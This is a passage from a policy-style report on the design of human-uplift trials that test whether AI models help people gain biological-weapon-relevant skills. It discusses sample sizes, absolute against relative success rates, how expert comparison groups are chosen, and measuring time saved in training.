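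Trials should then divide participants by both training and ability before assigning them to a model or to the internet alone. Researchers could then see whether a model helps everyone a little or a few people a lot. This would require a much larger trial. If researchers split participants into two equal groups, the difference between the groups' uplifts has about twice the margin of error of the overall uplift. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many people, or more than 600 for a trial like Active Site's. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, according to METR, though most of the costs were fixed. Using each person's exact scores instead of "high" and "low" groups would somewhat reduce the number of participants needed, and several companies could share the cost.

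Reports should give absolute success rates as well as ratios. Among 20 million graduates, a model that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 1% has a tenfold effect and adds 180,000 capable people, while one that raises it from 20% to 30% has only a 1.5-fold effect but adds 2 million. However, absolute rates come from harmless stand-in tasks, which may be easier or harder than making a weapon, so they don't estimate the chance that an attack would work. Small trials can also miss rare successes. Even if none of 77 participants succeeded, the true rate could be as high as 3.8%, or about 760,000 of the 20 million graduates.

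A company that compares a model with experts should say what population they come from and how it chose them. "World-leading specialists in this technique, chosen by performance" is a very different standard from "people with PhDs in biology". The type of expert also matters when experts judge the results. In Gupta and colleagues' biology test, technical experts gave the plans made with the model a 7% average chance of delivering a weapon, while security experts gave them 25%. But a narrow population may have only a few hundred members, many of them busy or unwilling to help, so a company may get five participants instead of 36, and a very wide margin of error.

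Finally, trials should measure how much training time a model saves by recording when each person first reaches the required standard. Righetti assumes that among people who intend an attack, the number willing to keep going halves each time the required effort doubles. Under this assumption, cutting a year of training to three months would make four times as many people willing to finish. Cutting 45 days to 31, as models seemed to do for cell culture in the Active Site trial, would make about 45% more people willing. The forecasters Righetti surveyed expected the number to fall faster than this as effort rises, so saving time would matter more if they are right.

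Measuring this takes months, and some participants will quit. Researchers would have to count them as unfinished instead of dropping them. Otherwise, the model could look better because the slowest learners had left. A long trial also teaches people skills that a few of them could misuse. The results can also be out of date by the time they arrive: four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. METR suggests running detailed trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for each new model in between. That works when a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, but not when anyone can download the model's weights.
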